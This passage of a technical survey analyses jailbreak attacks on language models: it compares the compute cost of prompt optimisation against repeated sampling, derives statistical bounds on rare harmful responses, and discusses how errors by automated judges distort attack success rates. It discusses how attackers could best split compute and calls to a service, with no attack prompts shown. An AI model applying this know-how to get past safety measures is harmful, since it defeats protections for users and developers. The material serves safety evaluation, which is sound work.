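By this estimate, the search was clearly worth the compute on Llama 2 7B DA. Plain sampling finds little on that model, which refuses so consistently that 91 of the 100 requests yielded no response judged harmful in 1,000 draws each. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling would probably have done better than GCG, since 1,000 draws came within four points of it using less than a twentieth of the compute. On the other two models, the methods are too close to rank, given the crude extrapolation and the small number of requests. False positives from the judge may also make the figures in the middle column too high.

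The best division of compute therefore depends on the model and the request. An attacker who cannot measure $p_0$ could sample first and optimise the prompt only for requests the model keeps refusing, since a long run of refusals is evidence that $p_0$ is small.

### Results at equal compute

Beyer and colleagues ran the five attacks in the table of costs against these four models on 100 HarmBench requests and stored the prompt from every step. They then sampled up to 50 responses to each stored prompt, and in some cases up to 500, so a single run provides data for many combinations of steps and samples. Because every schedule uses the same prompts, differences in the search can't explain differences in the results.

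In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Beyer and colleagues report that sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute. It also matched the standard protocol with up to 100 times less compute. (An earlier preprint gave a maximum gain of 48 points.)

Large gains at equal compute are possible because sampling takes very little compute compared with a completed search. Fifty responses add about 0.2% to the compute used by 250 GCG steps, so an attacker could offset them by running one fewer step.

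The reduction in compute comes mostly from stopping the search early. The most efficient plans matched the harm that the standard protocol reached by drawing 100 to 200 samples and running far fewer steps. For example, running one GCG step and drawing 150 samples used about as much compute as drawing 242 samples, or roughly 1/95 of the compute for a full search.

The success rate from a single response is also easy to match. On Llama 3.1 8B, one response to the finished GCG prompt succeeded on 32% of requests, and ten responses to the unmodified request succeeded on 31%. A single response therefore reveals little about the model's weaknesses. The similar rates don't show that the two prompts are equally good, because ten responses to the GCG prompt would succeed more often than one.

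When Beyer and colleagues aimed for higher levels of harm, the best plans used even more samples. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, these plans used 500 samples or close to it, the most the team tried, so the true optimum may be higher. PAIR gained less than the other attacks because it already draws a response at every step.

The measured efficiency is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers picked the most efficient combinations after seeing the results on the same 100 requests. An attacker would have to choose in advance. Their main efficiency curves also assume that further optimisation never makes a prompt worse, but they later found that it sometimes does. The exact figure of a 100-fold saving is therefore less certain than the general finding that standard attacks draw too few samples.

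The choice of schedule made little difference, and a made-up example suggests why. Suppose the probability that a sampled response is harmful rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.06 during a search. The probability of getting at least one harmful response is 0.95 with 50 samples from the last prompt, 0.87 with 50 samples spread evenly over the search, and 0.06 with one sample from the last prompt. The number of samples matters much more than when the attacker draws them. Spreading them out also protects against a poor final prompt.

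All the schedules were fixed before the search began. Beyer and colleagues suggest that an attack could instead use the responses seen so far to estimate whether another optimisation step or another sample would be the better use of compute. It could then stop early on easy requests and keep optimising on hard ones, so results from the fixed schedules probably understate what an attack can achieve with a given amount of compute.

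All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters. In a small additional test on Llama 3.1 70B, sampling also gave much better results for the same compute. But that test used only BEAST and PAIR, which do not compute gradients, so it doesn't show whether the same would be true of GCG or REINFORCE-GCG on a large model.

### What optimisation changed in the responses

The stored prompts also show why optimisation was often a poor use of compute. Beyer and colleagues compared the success of each attack's later prompts with that of its first, using 50 samples for each. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, improved consistently. AutoDAN improved its prompts on the circuit-breaker model and BEAST on Llama 3.1 8B, but neither made much progress elsewhere. AutoDAN had little room for improvement on the two undefended models because its handwritten templates already worked well there. When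 an attack draws a response at every step, its success rate can rise even if its prompts get no better, because it makes more attempts.

Where optimisation worked, it changed only part of the harm distribution. Throughout the search, StrongREJECT scores fell into the same three clusters: refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful answers. A few highly harmful answers appeared early, and later steps mainly made refusals less likely.

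It helps to split the harm probability into two factors. Let $u$ be the share of responses that are not refusals, and $s$ the share of those responses that are harmful. Then

$$p = u\,s$$

Beyer and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.1 as a non-refusal and tried several thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 for a harmful response. During GCG runs, $u$ rose while $s$ stayed nearly constant on three of the four models. The exception was Llama 2 7B DA, where $s$ changed noticeably.

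If $s$ stays at 0.4, for instance, raising $u$ from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the harm probability from 0.02 to 0.2. However long the search runs, it can't raise that probability above 0.4. Drawing more samples can still help once the search reaches this limit, because each compliant answer has a 40% chance of being harmful.

### Why expected harm had a similar effect

This pattern makes sense for a target-string objective, which rewards only a compliant opening. The expected-harm objective of Geisler and colleagues also rewards harm in the rest of the answer, yet the curves for REINFORCE-GCG looked much like those for GCG.

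The pattern persisted when StrongREJECT's judge both guided the search and scored the results, so a mismatch between judges is unlikely to be the main cause. Beyer and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Several explanations are possible, but none has direct experimental support yet.

One possible explanation is that removing refusals is the quickest way to raise expected harm. With $u = 0.05$ and $s = 0.4$, turning one percentage point of refusals into compliant answers adds 0.004 to $p$, while raising $s$ by one point adds only 0.0005. A search that optimises expected harm would then reduce refusals first and improve the quality of the answers later, and a run of 250 steps may end before the second stage begins. If this is right, $s$ should begin to rise in a longer run, or in one that starts from a prompt with few refusals.

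Drawing few responses per step may also limit what the attack can learn. A batch with one refusal and one compliant answer gives a clear signal towards compliance. Learning what makes a compliant answer more harmful requires several compliant answers of different quality in the same batch, which is rare early in the search. The seed adds to this problem because it is usually the same opening that a target-string attack uses.

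The limit might be the models' own ability. A few optimised tokens may determine whether a model answers, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks. StrongREJECT's judge gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which a model with one billion parameters may be unable to give on many topics. Sampling from a version of the same model without safety training would test this. If its answers had about the same $s$, there would be little left for any objective to improve. The change on Llama 2 7B DA suggests that ability is not the only limit, at least for that model.

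The average could also have stayed constant while the harmful share of compliant answers changed within individual requests. Suppose all the compliant answers at the start come from easy requests, and half of them are harmful. Later, 60% of the compliant answers to easy requests are harmful, but a third of all compliant answers now come from harder requests, where only 30% are harmful. The overall share is still 50%. Tracking each request separately would show whether this happened.

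REINFORCE-GCG appears to use a lot of compute for a small gain. At 250 steps, it uses as much compute as GCG plus another 75,000 samples, and that extra compute would be enough for about 800 more GCG steps. It raised the average success rate by only six to eight points. Its advantage on 50 draws was largest on Llama 2 7B DA, the model on which plain sampling did worst relative to GCG. A comparison at equal compute would have to give GCG those extra steps or samples, and might well remove much of the advantage on the other models.

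### Compute and an attacker's real costs

Counting FLOPs lets researchers compare attacks that work in very different ways. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that FLOPs put gradient steps, calls to a helper model and calls to the target on one scale, and can be converted into energy, time or money using a factor specific to the hardware or contract. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a FLOP total merges resources with different practical limits, and that the FLOPs used by closed commercial models are generally unknown. It instead compares attacks under an equal number of calls to the target.

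Even on the attacker's own machine, sampling reduces running time as much as it reduces FLOPs only if the attacker generates many responses at once and uses other optimisations, as Beyer and colleagues note. GCG can test its candidates in parallel, but a model generates a response one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle while data is read from memory.

Their formula for total cost also leaves out the judge, which has to be run on every response. This can add a lot to the cost when an attack draws hundreds of responses. In the Best-of-N experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost on the cheaper commercial models, because it was a more expensive model than the target. An attacker who can recognise success by eye doesn't have to pay for a judge, but reading the responses takes time.

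On a commercial service, the number of calls can matter more than the compute. An attacker may run the search on an open model and then send the finished prompt to the service, where each call costs money and puts the account at risk. If the attacker treats one call as equivalent to the compute for 100 local responses, a GCG step is equivalent to less than one call, and the whole search to about 230 calls. Optimisation is then worthwhile at much higher harm probabilities, provided that the prompt still works on the commercial model.

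The finding that attackers should sample more is best supported for open models, because anyone can run them without limits or monitoring. For a monitored service, the same data could support a long prompt search followed by a few carefully chosen calls. If evaluations reported the number of calls to the target model alongside the FLOPs, readers could weigh the two for their own case.

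## What a finite number of samples can show about rare harmful responses

Evaluators, like attackers, can draw only a limited number of samples. Suppose a model gives 1,024 harmless responses to a prompt. The probability $p$ of a harmful response might be zero, but it could also be one in a thousand, because a prompt with that probability would still produce 1,024 harmless responses in a row 36% of the time. Statistical methods can use the 1,024 responses to set an upper limit on $p$. With stronger assumptions, they can also forecast results for many more samples or prompts.

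### An upper bound on the harm probability

Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a method from 1934 for yes-or-no outcomes. The evaluator draws $n$ independent responses to one prompt, counts the harmful ones, $c$, and finds the value of $p$ at which $c$ or fewer harmful responses would occur only 5% of the time. Any larger $p$ makes the observed count even less likely, so this value is a 95% upper bound. If no response is harmful, it follows from

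$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{and therefore} \quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For other counts, the bound is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters $c+1$ and $n-c$.

| Harmful responses among 1,024 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Upper bound per million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0029 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0046 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0165 | 16,500 |

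The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, at most 5% of their bounds would fall below the true $p$.

Even if all 1,024 draws are harmless, the same prompt could therefore still produce about 2,900 harmful responses if users send it a million times. An evaluator would need about three million harmless draws to lower the bound to one per million.

Real users send many different requests. If 100 requests each produce 1,024 harmless responses, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 29 per million on their average harm probability, because all 102,400 responses count towards the average. The bound for any single request is still 2,900 per million. On average, up to five of the 100 separate bounds may be too low. For all 100 to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 7,400 per million.

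*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate smaller probabilities with fewer samples. The method adjusts the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often. It then samples from this altered model and reweights the responses by their probability under the original model, the same correction that off-policy responses need in a gradient estimate. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time.

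The evaluator needs access to the model's internals for this. The Clopper-Pearson bound also no longer applies, because the weighted samples are not yes-or-no outcomes. The estimate can be too low if the original model produces a kind of harmful response that the unsafe version rarely gives.

### Bounds for graded scores

When the judge gives graded scores, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a response scores at most $x$, and $F_n(x)$ the share of $n$ sampled responses that do. The inequality limits how far the observed share can exceed the true probability at any score:

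$$P\left( \sup_x \left[ F_n(x) - F(x) \right] > \varepsilon \right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here "sup" stands for the largest difference over all scores. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, which is 0.038 for 1,024 draws. With 95% confidence,

$$P(h(y) > x) \le \left[ 1 - F_n(x) \right] + 0.038 \quad \text{for every } x$$

If 2% of the sampled responses score above 0.5, for example, the true probability of such a score is at most 5.8%.

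The DKW bound is much looser for rare harm. If no response scores above 0.5, it gives 0.038, about 13 times the Clopper-Pearson bound for the same data. The DKW bound has to hold at every threshold, and its margin is the same whether high scores are common or rare. Reducing the margin to 0.0029 would take about 176,000 draws. An evaluator who fixes the threshold in advance is therefore better off converting the scores to yes or no and using Clopper-Pearson. The DKW bound is useful when the evaluator wants to choose the threshold after seeing the scores.

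Scholten and colleagues also derive a bound on the average score, the quantity that the expected-harm objective maximises. The bound uses a two-sided version of the inequality, with a margin of 0.042. Even if all 1,024 responses score zero, the upper bound on expected harm is still 0.042.

One proposed quick check for use during development is to add twice the standard deviation of the scores to their average. The result carries no guarantee, and it is zero whenever all the sampled scores are zero, so it cannot reveal harm that the sample missed.

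A high upper bound can also mislead, because it only means that the data don't rule out a high probability. In a test on a Llama 2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, greedy decoding indicated that the model had forgotten them, but the upper bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 28 sampled answers, the 95% bound exceeds 10% even if none of them leaks, whereas with 1,024 it does so only if more than 80 leak, which is clear evidence that the model still has the information.

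### Prompts and settings outside the sample

Each bound applies to one prompt. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only fixed inputs, and they suggest future work on all inputs within a certain number of edits. GCG searches for an edited prompt with a much higher harm probability than the original, so a bound of 0.0029 for the original doesn't limit the harm probability of the edited prompt.

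Changing the decoding settings also invalidates the bound. Scholten and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9. Suppose a harmful answer can only follow an opening with a probability of 0.05, and top-p discards that opening. All 1,024 draws will then be harmless, and the bound of 0.0029 will be correct for these settings. If a user turns top-p off, up to 5% of responses could be harmful. A new system prompt or a model update can have a similar effect, so the evaluator has to sample again after any such change.

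### Prompts chosen because their sampled rate looked high

The bounds also assume that the evaluator chose the prompt before seeing the samples, but attacks usually try many prompts and keep the one that seemed most harmful.

Suppose an attacker draws 20 responses to each of 500 prompts, all with a true harm probability of 0.05. The number of harmful responses per prompt then differs only by chance. The prompt with the highest count almost certainly has at least four harmful responses, and 72% of the time it has five or more, an observed rate of at least 25%. A confidence bound doesn't correct this overestimate. For five harmful responses out of 20, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is 0.10, twice the true value.

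The attacker can remove this bias by drawing new responses to the chosen prompt. Of 1,000 new responses, about 50 will be harmful. Because these responses played no part in choosing the prompt, the observed rate is unbiased and the confidence bounds hold. Hughes and colleagues' retest of successful Best-of-N prompts shows the size of the effect. Every prompt had produced a harmful response on the draw that selected it, but the prompts did so on only 46% of new draws from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

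The same effect can lead defenders to underestimate the probability of harm. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, all with a harm probability of 0.004, and releases one that produces no harmful response in 1,024 draws. Each version has a 1.7% chance of this result, but there is a 15% chance that at least one of the ten achieves it. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.0029, which is below the true probability.

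Sampling until the first harmful response and then estimating $p$ as one over the number of draws also biases the estimate upward. A first harmful response on draw 20, for example, gives an estimate of 1/20. If the true $p$ is 0.01, such estimates average 0.047, because an occasional early harmful response produces a very high estimate.

The compute comparison by Beyer and colleagues also has a selection effect, because the plan was chosen in hindsight. Sampling new responses to the stored prompts would remove the effect of lucky samples, and testing the same plan on new requests would show whether it works beyond the original set.

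### Extrapolating to more draws

A researcher who has 100 draws per request may want to estimate the success rate within 1,000. Inserting each request's observed rate, $\hat{p} = c/n$, into $1-(1-\hat{p})^N$, where $N$ is the larger number of draws, gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, a request with a harm probability of 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no harmful response in 100 draws. The estimate is then zero, although the request has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one harmful response within 1,000 draws.

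The beta model described earlier avoids this by estimating how harm probabilities vary across all requests. If they follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of requests that survive $n$ draws is

$$1-\text{ASR@}n = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n \; \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \; dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\, \beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The fraction inside the integral is the beta density, and dividing by the beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes it integrate to one. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^n$ raises the exponent of $1-p$ by $n$, so the integral equals $B(\alpha,\beta+n)/B(\alpha,\beta)$. For large $n$, this ratio falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$.

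The requests with the lowest harm probabilities determine the exponent. After $n$ draws, the requests that have not produced a harmful response are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/n$. Near zero the density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, so the share of requests below $1/n$ is proportional to $(1/n)^\alpha$.

If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1.8$, the average harm probability is 0.1, ASR@50 is about 0.51 and ASR@1000 is about 0.73. Each tenfold increase in draws per request multiplies the share of requests that have produced no harmful response by 0.63, so reaching a 95% success rate would take about 4.6 million draws per request.

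Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a similar power law, $1-(1-L_1)k^{-\gamma}$, to the leakage from unlearned models over $k$ draws. Here $L_1$ is the leakage on one draw, and leakage grows faster when $\gamma$ is larger. For negative preference optimisation, the two values given earlier, 0.206 on one draw and 0.745 over 128, give a $\gamma$ of about 0.23. The curve starts from a single draw, where the power law is least accurate if the beta model is right. In the example above, extrapolating from one draw would put ASR@1000 at 0.77 instead of 0.73.

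### How accurate the beta forecasts were

Feng and colleagues test the beta model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They use 159 HarmBench requests, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini), two judges and three attacks. One attack applies Best-of-N's random text alterations, and the other two use trained models to write suffixes or rewrite requests. Each attempt generates a new prompt as well as a new response, so a request's harm probability is an average over the prompts the attack produces.

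For each of the 12 combinations, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then gave the model only 100 attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the success counts, which accounts for the noise in small samples, and extrapolated from the measured rate:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

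The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that inserts each observed rate directly. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract and main results give 1.66.) Six of the twelve combinations had true success rates above 97%, so estimates for them could be less than 3 points too high. The advantage remained large on the other six, where the average error was 2.5 points, compared with 17.3 for direct insertion.

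The model also explains why one attack can overtake another as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the suffix-writing attack had the higher success rate on one attempt, but the random alterations overtook it by the 15th. With HarmBench's judge, the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.16 for suffixes and 0.37 for alterations, so fewer requests kept failing after many alterations. The formula implies that risk grows slowly when $\alpha$ is small, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point.

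For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more requests is better than drawing many responses to each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

The forecasts have several weaknesses:

- They were too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest error was six points, for random alterations on GPT-4.1 mini, where the model predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.
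- The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine combinations. The poor fits tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1.
- The main test extrapolates only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000.
- The fitted values apply only to the requests, attack, target and judge that produced them.

The beta model also can't represent requests that are impossible to break, such as those a filter always blocks. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests has a harm probability of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. A hundred harmless responses aren't enough to distinguish an impossible request from one with a harm probability of one in 10,000, so it may take far more draws to see where the success rate levels off.

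### Extrapolating to more prompts

A developer may instead want to know what happens when users send far more prompts than the evaluation contained. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any single prompt among tens of thousands. They focus on the highest probabilities because a few prompts often account for most of the risk.

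Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds often rises linearly with $\log n$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size. If it keeps shrinking by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in rarity, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The most harmful of 100,000 prompts would then have a harm probability of about 0.017, far higher than any in the evaluation.

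In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested four Anthropic models on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text instead of sampling responses. Their forecasts of the highest such probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

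The forecast was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance.

A smaller test came closer to measuring harm probabilities as defined here. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5. Sampling makes the method harder to use, because a prompt with no harmful response in the sample has no usable score. The ten highest rates in a sample are also partly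 due to chance, and this selection effect can distort the line fitted to them.

These forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They don't cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, and an optimised suffix is an extreme case of this. Jones and colleagues tested only deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, whereas commercial models can receive billions of queries.

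They see optimisation as an alternative to forecasting, with different errors. A search can find harmful behaviour too rare for any ordinary user to encounter, but it can also miss common behaviour if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or stops making progress. An optimised attack is therefore better evidence about determined attackers, while a forecast is better evidence about ordinary traffic.

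### Judge errors over many draws

All of these methods depend on the judge's verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports false-positive rates separately because false positives directly inflate the measured success rate. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses has little effect on ASR@1. Over 50 draws, however, the chance of at least one false success is

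$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22$$

and over 1,000 draws it is above 99%. The beta forecasts have the same problem, because Feng and colleagues compare their predictions with later verdicts from the same judge. Their small errors show that they can predict what the judge will flag, which may differ from how often the model causes harm.

Missed detections have the opposite effect. If the judge detects only three quarters of harmful responses and flags none in a sample of 1,024, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful responses is 0.0039 instead of 0.0029.

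The false-positive rate probably depends on the type of response. A constant rate of 0.5% would produce an ASR@50 of 0.22 even if no response were harmful, but in the experiments by Beyer and colleagues, BEAST had an ASR@50 of only 0.03 on the circuit-breaker model. StrongREJECT's judge evidently produces few false positives on clear refusals. Most of its false positives are presumably compliant answers that are vague, wrong or off-topic, so an attack that turns refusals into useless answers could raise ASR@n without producing more harm.

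In a test by Nguyen and colleagues with 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, while the stricter judge counted half. An informal manual review put the figure at 42%, so most of the stricter judge's successes seem to be real.

### Correcting for false positives

Beyer and colleagues used a human check to correct their success rates. The check confirmed 59% of the greedy responses that the judge had flagged as harmful, and 54% of flagged responses that were the only one flagged in their run. They chose runs with a single flagged response because these are the most likely to be false successes. For single responses, they multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. For repeated sampling, they estimated the chance that at least one of the flagged responses is actually harmful.

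If each flagged response has a 0.54 probability of being truly harmful, independently of the others, a run with one flagged response has a 54% chance of being a real success. The chance rises to 79% with two flagged responses and 98% with five. Most successful runs had several, so correcting for false positives changes little. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@50 falls from 0.65 to 0.62.

The corrected rates for single responses don't match the stated method. Multiplying GCG's 0.32 on Llama 3.1 8B by the stated precision of 0.59 gives 0.19, but the table gives 0.25, which implies a precision of nearly 0.8. With the stated precision, the corrected rates are 0.15 for Gemma and 0.19 for Llama, so Gemma still looks safer when only one response is sampled. The table also has misprints, including a success rate that rises after the correction.

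The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Responses to the same prompt are often similar, and a judge that scores one wrongly will probably score the others wrongly too. In an apparent example from the paper, the romance-scam request with the mislabelled target, the judge scored the off-topic response above 0.9. If 20 responses to this prompt make the same mistake, 20 positives are hardly better evidence than one.

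In the extreme case, where the positives for each request are either all real or all false, a precision of 0.54 would give GCG a corrected ASR@50 of 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B instead of 0.62. The true figure probably lies between the two, though it could be higher if the judge is more accurate on requests with many positives. Beyer and colleagues call their corrected rates a conservative lower bound because the rates leave out harmful responses that the judge missed, but this holds only if dependent errors don't raise the rates by more than the missed responses lower them.

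*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies a harsher correction, multiplying the whole success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate among the attacks to the lowest. The correction is reasonable when each success depends on one flagged response, as it does when Best-of-N stops at its first positive. It is too severe when a request has several positives and the judge's errors on them are at least partly independent.

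*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis et al., 2026) recommends judging the same response repeatedly. This removes random errors, but a judge that consistently mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one will flag it every time.

Requiring two flagged responses out of 50 lowers the chance of a false success from 22% to 2.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, again only if the errors are independent. It also discards real successes in which only one response is harmful. People could check more directly by reading several flagged responses for each request and recording how often all of them are false positives. This would measure how dependent the errors are, which the current corrections have to assume.
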